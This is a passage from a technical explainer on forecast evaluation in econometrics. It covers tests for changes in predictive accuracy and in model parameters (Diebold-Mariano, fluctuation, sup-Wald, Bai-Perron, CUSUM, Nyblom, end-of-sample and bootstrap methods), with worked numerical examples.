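The statistic stays near 1 and never reaches 1.96, however large $D$ is. The fluctuation test has much the same problem because it uses the same noise estimate.

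Iacone and colleagues therefore recommend two other tests for brief episodes. If the date of the episode is known, the *S test* compares the differential's distance from its average during the episode with its distance at other times. If the date is unknown, the *MAX procedure* splits the sample into a training period and a later monitoring period, and signals a change if the largest absolute differential falls in the monitoring period. When nothing changes, the largest value is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the false alarm rate is the monitoring period's share of the sample, which is 3.6% for three quarters out of 83. The largest differential was 96.84 in 2020, compared with 6.03 in all earlier years.

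They also ran 10,000 simulations, each with 80 forecasts from two forecasters who observe the same input with some error. The table gives rejection rates, in percent, when the variance of one forecaster's observation error is four times that of the other for part or all of the sample.

| Periods with the larger error | Diebold-Mariano | Fluctuation | S test | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 100% | 99% | 5% | 6% |
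| Last 20 | 55% | 88% | 15% | 15% |
| Last one | 5% | 3% | 43% | 34% |

No test did well in all three cases. The S test and MAX procedure are meant to detect something unusual, so they hardly ever reject when one forecaster is worse throughout. An analyst therefore needs some idea of how long the change might last before choosing a test.

Iacone and colleagues advise forecasters to leave short periods of extreme instability out of the main evaluation. This restores the test's ability to detect differences in ordinary times, and in their example it gives the right answer about the SPF. But the test then covers only ordinary periods, and they acknowledge that crises often matter more because the risk of catastrophic errors is greater. In 2020 the SPF followed the collapse and recovery of GDP well, which many users would want to know. Dropping crises could also help an analyst who favours a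 model that failed in them. Reporting the ordinary quarters and the crisis separately, with the dates of the crisis stated, avoids both problems, although a few quarters from one crisis provide little evidence about the next.

### Short samples and unknown models

In the fluctuation test, a long evaluation window averages away brief advantages, but a short one contains too few forecasts for the usual critical values to be reliable. Iacone and colleagues report that, in Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, windows of 10% of the sample produced the wrong rate of false positives. Trying several windows and reporting the most favourable result would add the same kind of error as searching over training windows.

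Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, developed a version for short windows. It uses the same rolling statistic, but its critical value comes from the theory of extreme values, which describes the largest of many random results. For $n$ forecasts and a window of $m$, the critical value at the 5% level is, apart from a small correction,

$$c \approx a + \frac{3.66}{a}, \quad\text{where } a = \sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{n}{m}-1\right)}.$$

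Their rule of thumb for the window is $0.3\,n^{0.65}$, rounded down. With 200 forecasts, this gives a window of nine and a critical value of about 3.95.

Short windows also help when outsiders don't know how the forecasters fitted their models, as in the SPF. A small error in a forecaster's estimated parameters may affect many forecasts in a row, and the Diebold-Mariano test can then reject equal accuracy because of that error rather than a difference between the models themselves. If the error adds a constant $c$ to the differential, it adds $\sqrt{m}\,c/\hat{\omega}$ to the rolling statistic, where $m$ is the window length, so it matters less in a window of nine than in one of 200.

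Demetrescu and colleagues measured false positive rates using two equally good models fitted by instrumental variables, a method for inputs that are correlated with the noise. With 50 observations before the first forecast and 200 forecasts, the rate was 45% for the Diebold-Mariano test, 41% for a fluctuation test with a window of 40% of the sample, and 15% for the new test. With 200 earlier observations and 100 forecasts, the rates were 28%, 18% and 7%. The new test gave far fewer false positives than the others, but still too many when the forecaster started with little data. These are demanding cases; for models fitted by ordinary least squares, the Diebold-Mariano test's rate stayed between 4% and 7%.

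None of this solves the shortage of data. In another simulation, one model was better in the first tenth of the sample, the other was better in the last tenth, and they were equally good in between. The table shows how often each test rejected its null hypothesis, with 200 observations before the first forecast.

| Number of forecasts | New test | Diebold-Mariano | Fluctuation, 40% window |
|---|---|---|---|
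| 50 | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| 100 | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| 200 | 16% | 3% | 4% |
| 400 | 34% | 3% | 8% |

With 50 forecasts, the new test rejected less often than the 5% expected from chance. Even with 400 forecasts, a century of quarterly data, it missed the difference about two times in three. So failing to find a change in a short series is weak evidence that accuracy was stable.

Changing volatility can also cause false positives. If the differentials become much noisier halfway through, a statistic that assumes constant noise tends to be too large in the noisy half. When Demetrescu and colleagues raised the variance of the simulated series fivefold near the end of the evaluation, a short-window fluctuation test gave false positives in 33 to 75% of runs. They correct for this by dividing each differential by an estimate of the standard deviation around its date. With this correction, the new test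 gave false positives in 4 to 13% of runs, with the highest rate when there were only 50 forecasts.

They then ran several hundred pairwise comparisons among the SPF and four simple statistical methods, using forecasts of GDP, inflation, unemployment and housing starts. The tests with short windows often rejected equal accuracy, while the Diebold-Mariano test mostly did not. The SPF typically did better in short recessions and about as well as the other methods in calmer times. After the correction for changing volatility, fewer results were significant, so some of the original rejections may have been false positives. The pandemic again caused problems for GDP and unemployment, where the extreme errors of 2020 raised the estimated noise for the whole sample.

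### Searching for an interval of unknown length

The fluctuation test shows when an advantage occurred, but the analyst must fix the window's length in advance. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched over the length too. They used about 90,000 individual British prices a month to forecast inflation up to 24 months ahead. In theory, such detail should improve on a forecast from past inflation alone only when the economy suffers large shocks, so they expected any advantage to be temporary.

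Their null hypothesis is one-sided: the forecast from individual prices is never better than the benchmark, at any date or horizon. This differs from the fluctuation test's null of equal accuracy, which is also false if the new forecast is worse. The scan has three steps:

1. For every interval of consecutive months within set limits, at most 12 months in their application, and for every horizon, add up the loss differentials. These are the benchmark's absolute error minus that of the new forecast. Divide the sum by a measure of its expected size.
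2. Keep the largest result over all intervals and horizons.
3. To see how large chance alone could make it, multiply each differential's deviation from its interval's average by a random number and repeat the whole search. The p-value is the share of many such repetitions in which the largest result exceeds the real one.

If the differentials are correlated over time, the random numbers in step 3 are as well. The scaling in step 1 also needs care in short intervals. For an interval of $k$ months with a summed differential of $S$ and a sum of squared deviations of $Q$, the statistic is

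$$\frac{S}{k^{1/2-\gamma}\,Q^{\gamma}}.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 would divide by the interval's own variation, as a t-test does. But among many short intervals, a few will have very little variation by chance, and dividing by it would exaggerate their results. Chen and colleagues chose 0.1 because it most reliably avoided excess false positives in their simulations.

The forecast from individual prices was less accurate than the benchmark at every horizon before 2020 and more accurate at nearly every horizon afterwards, and the scan detected periods in which it was more accurate. To take advantage of this without hindsight, Chen and colleagues combined it with the benchmark and a forecast from economic data, giving more weight to forecasts that had recently been accurate. The combination was about as accurate as the benchmark before 2020 and more accurate at all 24 horizons afterwards.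 This fits the theory about large shocks, but the sample contains only one inflation surge of this size. A significant result from the scan is therefore evidence that the advantage was real during that surge, but it is not evidence that the advantage will return in the next one.

### Checking again and again

The critical values so far allow for searching through one completed sample. Someone who monitors a deployed model may also run a new test every month or quarter. With 20 independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

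$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

A team that tests each quarter's new data at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of a false alarm within five years, even if accuracy never changed. If each check instead uses all the data collected so far, the results are correlated and the chance falls to about 25%, which is still five times the intended rate. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the 20 checks. Each check then uses a level of 0.25%, which raises the threshold for the test statistic from 1.96 to 3.02.

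The test by Demetrescu and colleagues also works as a monitoring rule, because its threshold covers every position of the window at once:

1. Fix the number of forecasts to monitor, $n$, and the window length, $m$. Calculate the critical value $c$.
2. Estimate the noise $\hat{\omega}$ from earlier differentials. If there are none, start with the first window and update the estimate as data arrive.
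3. After each new outcome, calculate the average differential over the last $m$ forecasts.
4. Signal a change as soon as this average is more than $c\,\hat{\omega}/\sqrt{m}$ away from zero.

In theory, the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period is then 5%. In simulations of the test with 200 forecasts and ordinary regressions, the actual rate was 6 to 8%. The rule assumes that the two models are equally accurate at the start. If one is already better, the rule will eventually signal that difference even if nothing changes.

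A higher threshold makes false alarms less likely but delays detection of a real change. Suppose there are 200 forecasts, a window of nine, and independent differentials with a standard deviation of 1. With a critical value of 3.95, the rolling average must exceed 1.32. If the expected differential jumps from 0 to 2, the expected rolling average after $k$ new forecasts is $2k/9$, which passes 1.32 at the sixth forecast. With a threshold of 1.96, the rolling average would need to reach only 0.65, which takes three forecasts. But 200 forecasts contain 22 non-overlapping windows of nine, so the chance of a false alarm would be at least 68%.

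Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the expected differential jumps to 1, the rolling average settles around 1 and reaches 1.32 only because of noise. Each full window then has only about a 17% chance of triggering the alarm. A longer window would detect such a change more reliably, but after a large change it would take longer to fill with new forecasts. The best settings depend on how harmful a false alarm is compared with another month of poor forecasts. A shop that can refit its sales model overnight can accept frequent false alarms, while a bank that needs months to validate a new credit model has more reason to wait.

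## How can one test whether the fitted parameters have changed?

A rolling evaluation that refits the model at every origin produces a series of fitted parameters as well as a series of errors. Suppose a shop forecasts monthly sales as a constant plus a slope times its advertising budget. If advertising becomes less effective, the fitted slope should fall over time. But the fitted slope also varies when the true slope is constant, because each training window contains different noise.

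### Reading a plot of rolling estimates

Analysts usually plot the estimate from each training window, with a band of 1.96 standard errors on either side. The plot is useful for finding possible changes to test, but its shape is easy to misread. If the window covers 60 months and moves by one month at a time, one unusual month affects 60 consecutive estimates. A few such months can produce a smooth rise and fall that lasts for years.

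The plot also doesn't show how fast a change happened. Suppose the true slope jumps from 1.0 to 1.5 and the window is 60 months long. Thirty months after the jump, half the data in the window are from before it, so the estimate is about 1.25. The estimate reaches 1.5 only after 60 months. A sudden change therefore looks like a gradual one that lasts as long as the window. *The distribution of rolling regression estimators* (Cai and Juhl, 2023) shows that a rolling regression estimates the average coefficient over the window, not its current value.

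The usual bands are too narrow for judging the whole plot because their 95% chance of containing the true value applies to each date separately. Cai and Juhl simulated a regression with a constant slope and estimated it over windows of 20% of the data. In samples of 200 to 600 observations, the bands contained the true slope at every date in only 19 to 27% of runs.

To fix this, they replace 1.96 with a larger number that depends on the window size. It is 3.499 for windows of 10% of the sample, 3.265 for 20% and 2.825 for 50%. In the same simulations, the wider bands contained the whole path in 84% of runs with 200 observations and 95% with 600. The bands also provide a rough test for parameter change. A constant slope would plot as a horizontal line, so if no horizontal line fits inside the band across the whole plot, the slope has probably changed.

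Wider bands don't help if the model leaves out a trend. Take an autoregression, which forecasts each value from the previous one, and a series that rises steadily by $k$ over the sample with independent noise of variance $s^2$. The true effect of the previous value is zero, but a regression without a trend gives a coefficient of about

$$\frac{k^2}{k^2 + 12s^2},$$

which is the trend's share of the total variance. With a rise of 4 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, this is 0.84. In windows of 20% of the data, the rise is only 0.8 and the false coefficient about 0.18. That was still enough to ruin the corrected bands, which contained the true path in 6% of Cai and Juhl's runs with 600 observations. When they let the intercept change smoothly over time, coverage rose to between 95 and 99%.

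### A date chosen in advance

If the analyst has a particular date in mind, such as a change in the law, the standard test is the one Gregory Chow published in 1960. It compares one regression on all the data with two separate regressions, before and after the date. Let $SSR_0$ be the sum of squared residuals from the single regression and $SSR_1$ the sum from the two separate ones. With $T$ observations and $q$ coefficients,

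$$F = \frac{(SSR_0 - SSR_1)/q}{SSR_1/(T-2q)}.$$

Splitting the data always lowers the sum of squared residuals, so the question is whether it falls by more than chance would explain. Suppose the shop has 60 months of data and two coefficients, and splitting lowers the sum from 120 to 100. Then

$$F = \frac{20/2}{100/56} = 5.6.$$

The 5% critical value is about 3.2. If nothing had changed, a result this large would occur only about 0.6% of the time.

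This calculation requires independent noise of constant variance and a date chosen without looking at the data. Even then, a significant result doesn't establish that the change happened on that date. If the shop's slope changed in month 40, splitting the data at month 30 could also give a large $F$. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) gives the example of economists who tested whether the Federal Reserve set interest rates differently under different chairmen. A significant difference may reflect a change at some time other than when the chairman changed.

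### A date found by searching

Often the analyst has no date in mind and notices a likely one on a plot. Testing that date as if it had been chosen in advance exaggerates the evidence, as it does when one searches for changes in accuracy. The *sup-Wald test* takes the search into account:

1. Choose the range of candidate dates, usually leaving out the first and last 15% of the sample.
2. Calculate the Wald statistic at each date. In the simple case above, it is $W = qF$.
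3. Keep the largest value. Its date is the estimated date of the change.
4. Compare this value with a critical value for the largest of many correlated statistics.

For the shop, $W$ is $2 \times 5.6 = 11.2$. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives corrected critical values for the test. For two coefficients, with the usual 15% of the sample excluded at each end, they are 10.00 at the 10% level and 11.72 at the 5% level. If the shop found its date by searching, its $W$ is significant at the 10% level but no longer at the 5% level.

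The critical value depends on the range of dates searched. At the 5% level, it is 5.97 for the middle date alone, 9.13 for the middle fifth of the sample and 12.80 for all but the first and last 5%. A statistic of 11.2 is therefore significant in the search of the middle fifth but not in the widest search. An analyst who sees a likely date on a plot and then searches only around it can get a significant result unfairly.

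The critical value also rises with the number of coefficients allowed to change, from 8.68 for one to 27.13 for ten. If only the advertising slope is in doubt, testing it alone makes a change easier to detect, provided the constant does not change.

### Several changes

The sup-Wald test can miss changes that partly cancel. Suppose the mean of a series is 0 for 20 months, 1.5 for the next 20 and 0 again for the last 20, with noise of variance 1. Allowing for both changes lowers the expected sum of squared residuals by about 30. The best single split lowers it by only about 7.5, and the remaining variation in the mean inflates the estimated noise variance. Ignoring sampling variation, the statistic is about 5.4, well below the critical value of 8.68.

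Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed tests for several changes in 1998. The guide to *sysbreak* (2026), software that also handles models with several equations, recommends this order:

1. Test no changes against any number up to a maximum, such as three. This *double-maximum test* finds the best fit with one change, with two and so on, and keeps the largest weighted statistic. If it isn't significant, stop.
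2. Otherwise, test one change against two. To do this, look for a further change within each stretch between the estimated dates.
3. Continue with two against three, and so on, until a test fails to reject. Then report the dates and coefficients.

A procedure that starts by testing for one change against none would often stop too early in cases like the temporary rise. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, therefore consider double-maximum tests the most useful for determining whether anything changed. These tests detect changes nearly as well as a test that assumes the correct number of changes.

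A computer can check every combination of change dates efficiently because many combinations share the same stretches of consecutive months. Five changes in 60 months can fall in about five million ways, but these are all made from at most 1,830 different stretches. The computer can fit the model to each stretch once and then combine the results.

Boldea and Hall advise testing at the 1% level when the sequence may include five tests, so that the chance of an error in any of them is at most 5%. This seems stricter than necessary for avoiding false changes, because the procedure reports too many changes only if it rejects the true number, which a 5% test does about 5% of the time. The 1% level makes more sense when the individual tests reject too often, as they can with autocorrelated data.

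One can also choose the number of changes with an information criterion, which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for each change. In the simulations that Boldea and Hall review, sequential tests did better than older criteria, but a newer criterion, which penalises each change as heavily as three coefficients, did better than sequential tests when the noise was autocorrelated.

These tests usually require each stretch to contain at least 15% of the sample, so in 60 months of data they can't find two changes less than nine months apart. They are more powerful if the analyst can correctly assume something about the changes. *Rbreak* (2026), another software package, tests for changes under such assumptions, for example that the coefficients return to their original values after the second change. The assumption should come from outside knowledge, such as knowing that the government introduced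 a tax and then repealed it.

### Cumulative errors and gradual drift

The CUSUM test, which Brown, Durbin and Evans published in 1975, doesn't require the analyst to specify the number of changes. It adds up forecast errors, so small errors in the same direction accumulate. At each date, the analyst fits the model on all earlier data, forecasts the next value and divides the error by its expected size. Before this division, the errors are the one-step errors of a rolling evaluation with an expanding window. With $n$ errors, the running total signals a change at the 5% level if it crosses a line that rises from $0.948\sqrt{n}$ to three times that value, or the matching line below zero. The *estat sbcusum* command in the statistics program Stata can also run the test on the residuals from a single regression on all the data.

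The CUSUM test can fail to detect a change in a slope. If advertising is measured as the difference from its average, an increase in the slope makes the forecasts too low in months of above-average advertising and too high in the others. The errors get larger, but they cancel in the running total that the test uses.

Nyblom's test, from 1989, is aimed at parameters that drift. Its alternative hypothesis is that the parameter takes a small random step every period. For a mean, the statistic is

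$$L = \frac{1}{T^2 s^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{t}(y_j - \bar{y})\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average of all the data and $s^2$ is the variance around it. If the mean is constant, the running sums stay fairly close to zero. If it rises, early values are mostly below the average and later ones mostly above, so the sums become strongly negative in the middle. The 5% critical value for one parameter is about 0.46. For a regression slope, one multiplies each residual by the input before adding it up.

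The table compares the tests on 60 observations with independent noise of standard deviation 1, for three ways in which the mean might change. Each value is the size of the statistic that the change alone would produce, as a multiple of the value needed for significance at the 5% level. Chance also affects the statistic, so a test with a value near 1 could easily turn out significant or not.

| Change in the mean | Sup-Wald | CUSUM | Nyblom |
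|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 1 halfway through | 1.73 | 0.85 | 2.17 |
| Rise of 1.5 in the middle 20 months only | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Steady rise from 0 to 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 2.05 |

The CUSUM test is weak after the jump because the errors shrink as the expanding window includes more of the new data, while the line keeps rising. Nyblom's test responds strongly to both the jump and the steady rise. A significant result doesn't distinguish between them or show when the change happened.

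The CUSUM and Nyblom tests can miss large changes because they estimate the noise from a model that assumes no change, and a large change inflates that estimate. The inflation is worse when the estimate allows for autocorrelation. Casini and Perron describe simulations in which a related test's chance of detecting a change falls towards zero as the change grows. They recommend tests that model the changes explicitly, such as the sup-Wald and double-maximum tests. Nyblom's test is still a reasonable supplement if the analyst expects slow drift, but its failure to reject is weak evidence against a large jump.

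### How precisely can one date a change?

Even when a change is beyond doubt, its date may be uncertain. For a single jump of size $d$ in a mean, with independent noise of variance $s^2$, Bai's standard method gives a 95% confidence interval that extends about

$$\frac{11\,s^2}{d^2}$$

observations on either side of the estimated date. That is about three months for a jump of 2 standard deviations, 11 months for a jump of 1 and 44 months for a jump of 0.5. In the last case, the interval is longer than the whole 60-month sample.

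More data from long before or after the jump make the averages on both sides more precise but hardly help to date the jump, because only nearby observations show exactly when it happened. An analyst can therefore be confident that sales are higher than they were five years ago without knowing whether they rose before or after a price cut. If the interval for the date covers several possible causes, the estimated date gives little reason to choose among them.

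These intervals are also too short when the change is small, so they contain the true date less than 95% of the time. Among the alternatives Casini and Perron compare, Elliott and Müller's method has the most accurate coverage, but its intervals are longer and can include the whole sample, even after a very large change, if the errors are autocorrelated or the model includes past values of the series. Eo and Morley's intervals are also longer than Bai's and tend to contain the true date more than 95% of the time. In Casini and Perron's simulations, their own method had accurate coverage and fairly short intervals after both small and large changes.

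### Changes near the end of the data

Forecasters care most about recent changes, but a test that leaves out the last 15% of the sample can't date a change to that period. With 120 months of data, this excludes the most recent 18. A version of Chow's test works with only a few observations after the change, but it assumes that the noise is independent and normally distributed. A long history doesn't remove the need for this assumption, because the distribution of an average of two or three errors depends heavily on the distribution of each error.

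Andrews (2002), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, solves this by taking the critical value from the series' own past. The test works even if only the latest observation is in doubt. Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2016), in *Tests for an End-of-Sample Bubble in Financial Time Series*, use the same approach to detect price bubbles that are still under way. In outline:

1. Decide how many recent observations, $m$, to test.
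2. Calculate a statistic from them, such as the sum of their squared errors.
3. Calculate the same statistic for every earlier run of $m$ consecutive observations.
4. Signal a change at the 5% level if the latest value exceeds the 95th percentile of the earlier ones.

With 120 months and $m = 3$, there are 115 earlier runs, and the latest three months have to be more unusual than about 95% of them. Autocorrelation doesn't require a correction, because it affects the earlier runs in the same way. One or two past bubbles have little effect in a long series, because they affect only a small share of the runs.

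The comparison fails if the noise has recently grown, because large errors would then be normal even with unchanged parameters. Astill and colleagues provide versions of the tests that adjust for changing volatility. In their simulations with 100 observations, the basic tests also gave somewhat too many false positives, especially with longer runs, because there were few earlier runs to compare with.

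A longer history makes the critical value more accurate but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect the change. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* points out that end-of-sample tests are not *consistent*, meaning the chance of detecting a real change doesn't approach 100% as the sample grows. All the evidence about the new conditions still comes from $m$ observations. After three months, a moderate change may be undetectable with any test.

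### False signals

All these tests can reject when no parameter has changed, often because autocorrelation produces runs of high or low values that look like shifts. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring values is 0.5 and halves with each further month. The variance of an average over many months is then about $(1+0.5)/(1-0.5) = 3$ times what it would be with independent noise, so an ordinary Wald statistic for a shift in the mean is about three times too large.

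Adding past values of the series to the model may remove the autocorrelation. Otherwise, the analyst can use standard errors that allow for it, but these are imprecise in short stretches of data. Regressions that forecast several months ahead need particular care because their errors overlap.

Changing variance causes similar trouble. The usual critical values assume constant variance, so a fall in volatility like the one in the mid-1980s makes them unreliable. Casini and Perron note that a change in the variance of the noise can distort the tests severely, while a change in the inputs alone has only a mild effect if that variance is constant. Boldea and Hall recommend always calculating critical values with a *wild bootstrap*, which works as follows:

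1. Fit the model to all the data without any change, and calculate the residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by 1 or −1, chosen at random.
3. Add the results to the fitted values to create an artificial series in which the parameters never change.
4. Run the whole test on this series, including the search for a date.
5. Repeat this 400 or 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the resulting statistics is the 5% critical value.

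Each residual keeps its size and date, so the artificial series are noisy in the same periods as the real one. The random signs remove any systematic shift, but they also remove autocorrelation, so the method isn't suitable when the errors are autocorrelated. Boldea and Hall expect that resampling blocks of consecutive residuals would work in that case, but nobody has proved it for tests of several changes.

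Trends make testing harder. A random walk has no fixed mean, so it can move to a new level and stay there for years, which looks like a shift. The usual critical values are also unreliable when a regression input behaves like a random walk. *Testing for Parameter Instability in Predictive Regression Models* (Georgiev, Harvey and colleagues, 2018) examines sup-Wald and Nyblom-type tests with such persistent inputs and proposes a bootstrap that keeps the inputs fixed. But according to Boldea and Hall, no theory yet covers using the sequential procedure with random walks.

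If two unrelated series both wander, the coefficients in a regression of one on the other can also appear to change. Analysing month-to-month changes in the series often avoids these problems but discards information about their level.

An analyst can find several changes in the mean of a series one at a time, because the best single date tends towards one of the true dates. Casini and Perron report that this fails for changes in a linear trend. An analyst who suspects two changes in slope should therefore estimate both dates together.

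### Models with many parameters, or none that mean anything

The classical tests assume a few coefficients with a fixed meaning. Gupta and Seo (2025), in *Optimal break tests for large linear time series models*, extend them to regressions whose number of coefficients grows with the sample. This includes flexible curves built from many simple functions. If nothing changed, the Wald statistic for $p$ coefficients at a given date averages about $p$ and has a variance of about $2p$, so they rescale it:

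$$Z = \frac{W - p}{\sqrt{2p}}.$$

With 100 coefficients, for example, a Wald statistic of 130 gives $Z = 2.1$. Gupta and Seo then combine the results from all candidate dates, which can reveal many changes that are each too small to notice but substantial together. The usual approach can reject far too often in such models because the observations depend on each other in a complicated way, so their test corrects for this dependence. When they applied the test to oil prices and economic output, the corrections could change the conclusion.

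This theory doesn't cover neural networks, whose individual weights have no stable meaning. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes many weights without changing the forecasts. Training a network twice on the same data from different random starting points also gives different weights. A plot of one weight across training windows would therefore move a lot even if the process being forecast hadn't changed.

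An analyst can compare the fitted networks' forecasts instead of their parameters. Every refitted network forecasts the same fixed set of inputs, such as 100 typical customers. If these forecasts differ much more between training windows than between repeated fits to the same window, the fitted relation has changed, though perhaps only because the windows contain different noise. To check this, the analyst can shuffle blocks of dates, refit the networks and count how often an equally large difference arises by chance. This requires many fits, which may take too much computation for a large network.

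Testing the forecast errors for a change takes less computation than testing the parameters directly. Shang, Cao and Sang (2022) did this in *Stopping time detection of wood panel compression* to decide when the glue in a wood panel had set. They had 72 successive light spectra from a probe in the panel, each with 1,951 values. They refitted a forecasting model as new spectra arrived, forecast the next spectrum and summarised each of the 69 forecasts in a single squared error. They then used Bai and Perron's method to look for one change in how these errors developed. This meant analysing one short series instead of thousands of values, but their method assumes exactly one change, so it estimates a date without first testing whether anything changed.

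Refitting also makes a change harder to find in the errors, because the model adapts and its errors shrink again. Perron and Yamamoto (2017), whose work Casini and Perron review, therefore recommend fitting the model only once when testing its losses for a change. A sup-Wald or double-maximum test on those losses works for any model, including one whose parameters the analyst can't see. But like the forecast breakdown test, it can reject just because the data became noisier.

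## Does a change in parameters mean a change in accuracy?

Rossi argues that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its accuracy to change. For example, the slope on advertising in a shop's forecasting model can easily change while the forecasts stay as accurate as before, and the forecasts can easily get worse while every fitted parameter looks the same. Someone who cares about accuracy should therefore test it directly instead of inferring it from tests of the parameters.

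The argument is easiest to check with numbers. Let $y$ equal $b$ times $x$ plus noise with variance 1, where $x$ averages zero, has variance $v$ and is independent of the noise. A model that ignores $x$ and always forecasts zero has an expected squared error of

$$1 + b^2 v.$$

The table compares this model with one that forecasts $y$ with a fixed slope of 1.

| | Slope $b$ | Variance of $x$ | Error, always zero | Error, slope of 1 |
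|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope changes: before | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Slope changes: after | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Slope constant: before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Slope constant: after | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

For the model that always forecasts zero, the error stays at 5 when the slope doubles, because $x$ becomes less variable at the same time. A break can therefore leave accuracy unchanged. Accuracy can also change without a break: in the bottom half of the table, the slope stays the same, but the error rises from 2 to 5 because $x$ becomes more variable.

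Both results reverse for the model that uses $x$. Its error doubles when the slope changes and stays at 1 when only the variance of $x$ changes. The examples therefore work only because the other model leaves out $x$. When a model uses $x$, its accuracy can stay the same after a break only if something else offsets the effect of the break. For example, if the slope rises from 1 to 1.5 with $v = 1$, the old slope adds 0.25 to the expected squared error, so the noise variance would have to fall from 1 to 0.75 at the same time.

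Such exact offsets must be rare. Slight changes in accuracy are more common, because small breaks add little to the error. If the slope changes by 0.2, the expected squared error rises by only 4%, which few tests could detect. Accuracy can also change when the parameters do not, and this requires no coincidence. If the noise variance doubles, so does the expected squared error of a model with correct parameters.

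### When two models are compared

Relative accuracy also depends on the sample size, because forecasters have to estimate the slope. With $n$ observations, estimation error adds about $1/n$ to the expected squared error, while using $x$ reduces it by $b^2v$. With 25 observations and $v = 1$, the model with $x$ is more accurate than a forecast of zero only if $b$ is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2 the two are equally accurate, even though $x$ helps to determine $y$. With 100 observations and the same $b$, the expected squared error of the model with $x$ would be lower by 0.03.

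Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, distinguish two questions: whether the larger model would be more accurate if we knew its true parameters, and whether it is more accurate with parameters estimated from the data at hand. A test designed for the first question can favour the larger model even when the smaller one had the lower error in the sample.

A break can also leave two models level. Suppose the slope was 1 throughout the training window and then falls to 0.5. The fitted slope is now too high by 0.5 and the forecast of zero implies a slope that is too low by 0.5, so apart from estimation error they do equally badly. In general, the two forecasts tie when the new slope is

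$$b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\bar{b}}{2} + \frac{s^2}{2\bar{b}S},$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average slope over the training window (weighted by $x^2$), $S$ is the sum of the squared values of $x$ in it, and $s^2$ is the noise variance. With $\bar{b} = 1$, $S = 25$ and $s^2 = 1$, this gives 0.52. But as the window fills up with lower slopes, the slope has to keep falling to preserve the tie, until it reaches 0.2. Rossi's example is valid, but no real slope is likely to follow that path for long.

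It is much easier for relative accuracy to change while the slope stays constant. If $b$ is 1, using $x$ lowers the mean squared error by about 1 when the variance of $x$ is 1, but by only 0.01 in a calm period when the variance is 0.01, because a predictor that hardly moves can't explain much. This may be why some predictors seem to work only in crises. Rossi cites a study by Ng and Wright, which found that the predictors that would have helped in the 2007–09 recession differed from those that help in normal times. Their slopes may have changed, or the predictors may just have started to vary more.

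### Other reasons for accuracy to change

Changing noise is probably the most common reason for a change in accuracy. The fall in economic volatility in the mid-1980s, for example, would have made forecasts more accurate even if nobody had improved a model. A forecast breakdown can also have more than one cause, as Giacomini and Rossi found for the Phillips curve.

Accuracy can also change because the model is misspecified, meaning that it has the wrong form or leaves something out. Rossi's example is a straight-line model of a process that switches between regimes, which will forecast better in some regimes than in others. But a misspecified model doesn't have to become less accurate over time. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows that if the series is stationary, leaving out a variable makes the forecasts worse, but not worse than the model's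 past fit would suggest. The model's constant absorbs the average effect of the missing variable, and the rest looks like noise. The forecasts become worse than the past fit suggests when the missing variable begins to behave differently.

Overfitting can also make accuracy change over time, because it does less harm as the training window expands. In *Understanding models' forecasting performance*, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2011) developed a way to split a model's performance into parts due to instability, predictive content and overfitting. They used it to study why economic models forecast exchange rates so poorly.

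Finally, the relation may have been a fluke. An analyst who tries 20 useless predictors will probably find at least one that looks significant by chance. When that predictor stops working on new data, the relation appears to have broken down, although it never existed.

In finance, a real relation can also disappear because people trade on it. Rossi cites evidence that some trading rules stopped working shortly after they were published, which could mean either that trading removed a real relation or that the relation was a fluke. Data from before the original study can help distinguish the two, since a fluke would probably fail in that data too.

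### When the parameters are the question

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objects to the widespread use of forecast comparisons to judge models. The Diebold-Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts. For comparing models, Diebold prefers full-sample methods, which he considers simpler and more compelling. Rossi agrees in part, accepting that forecast tests can lose power and that a researcher who wants to know whether a particular parameter changed may do better with an in-sample test.

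A test for a change in accuracy can have much less power than a test for a change in parameters. Suppose a slope rises by 0.5 halfway through 200 observations, the date is known, and both $x$ and the noise have variance 1. The expected statistic for a change in the slope is about 3.5, so a test at the 5% level detects the change about 94% of the time. If a forecaster keeps using the old slope, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 1.25, but individual squared errors vary so much that the expected statistic for this rise is only about 1.1. A test of accuracy would detect the rise about 20% of the time, even if the forecaster had known the old slope exactly.

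A test of the parameters can give a much earlier warning than a test of accuracy, provided the analyst tests the right parameter. Finding no change in accuracy over 100 or 200 forecasts is only weak evidence that the parameters stayed the same.

In a comment on Diebold's article, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) argue that protection against data mining remains a key reason to use out-of-sample tests. This protection matters most when the relation may be due to chance, because the full sample includes the data that suggested the relation. Out-of-sample tests give less protection if the analyst has used them on many versions of the model.

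I would not treat these positions as rivals, since they answer different questions.

### Why a shift in the mean does more damage

Some parameter changes matter a great deal for forecasting, though Rossi's argument could suggest that they don't. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, call location shifts the most pernicious change for forecasting models and consider them the main cause of large, repeated forecast failures in economics.

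In a model with noise of variance 1, a rise of 1 in the mean of the series increases the expected squared error of a single forecast from 1 to 2. A rise of 1 in the slope on a predictor $x$ with mean zero and variance 1 has the same effect. But after the mean rises, the forecasts are too low by 1 on average every month, whereas after the slope rises, they are on average too low when $x$ is positive and too high when it is negative.

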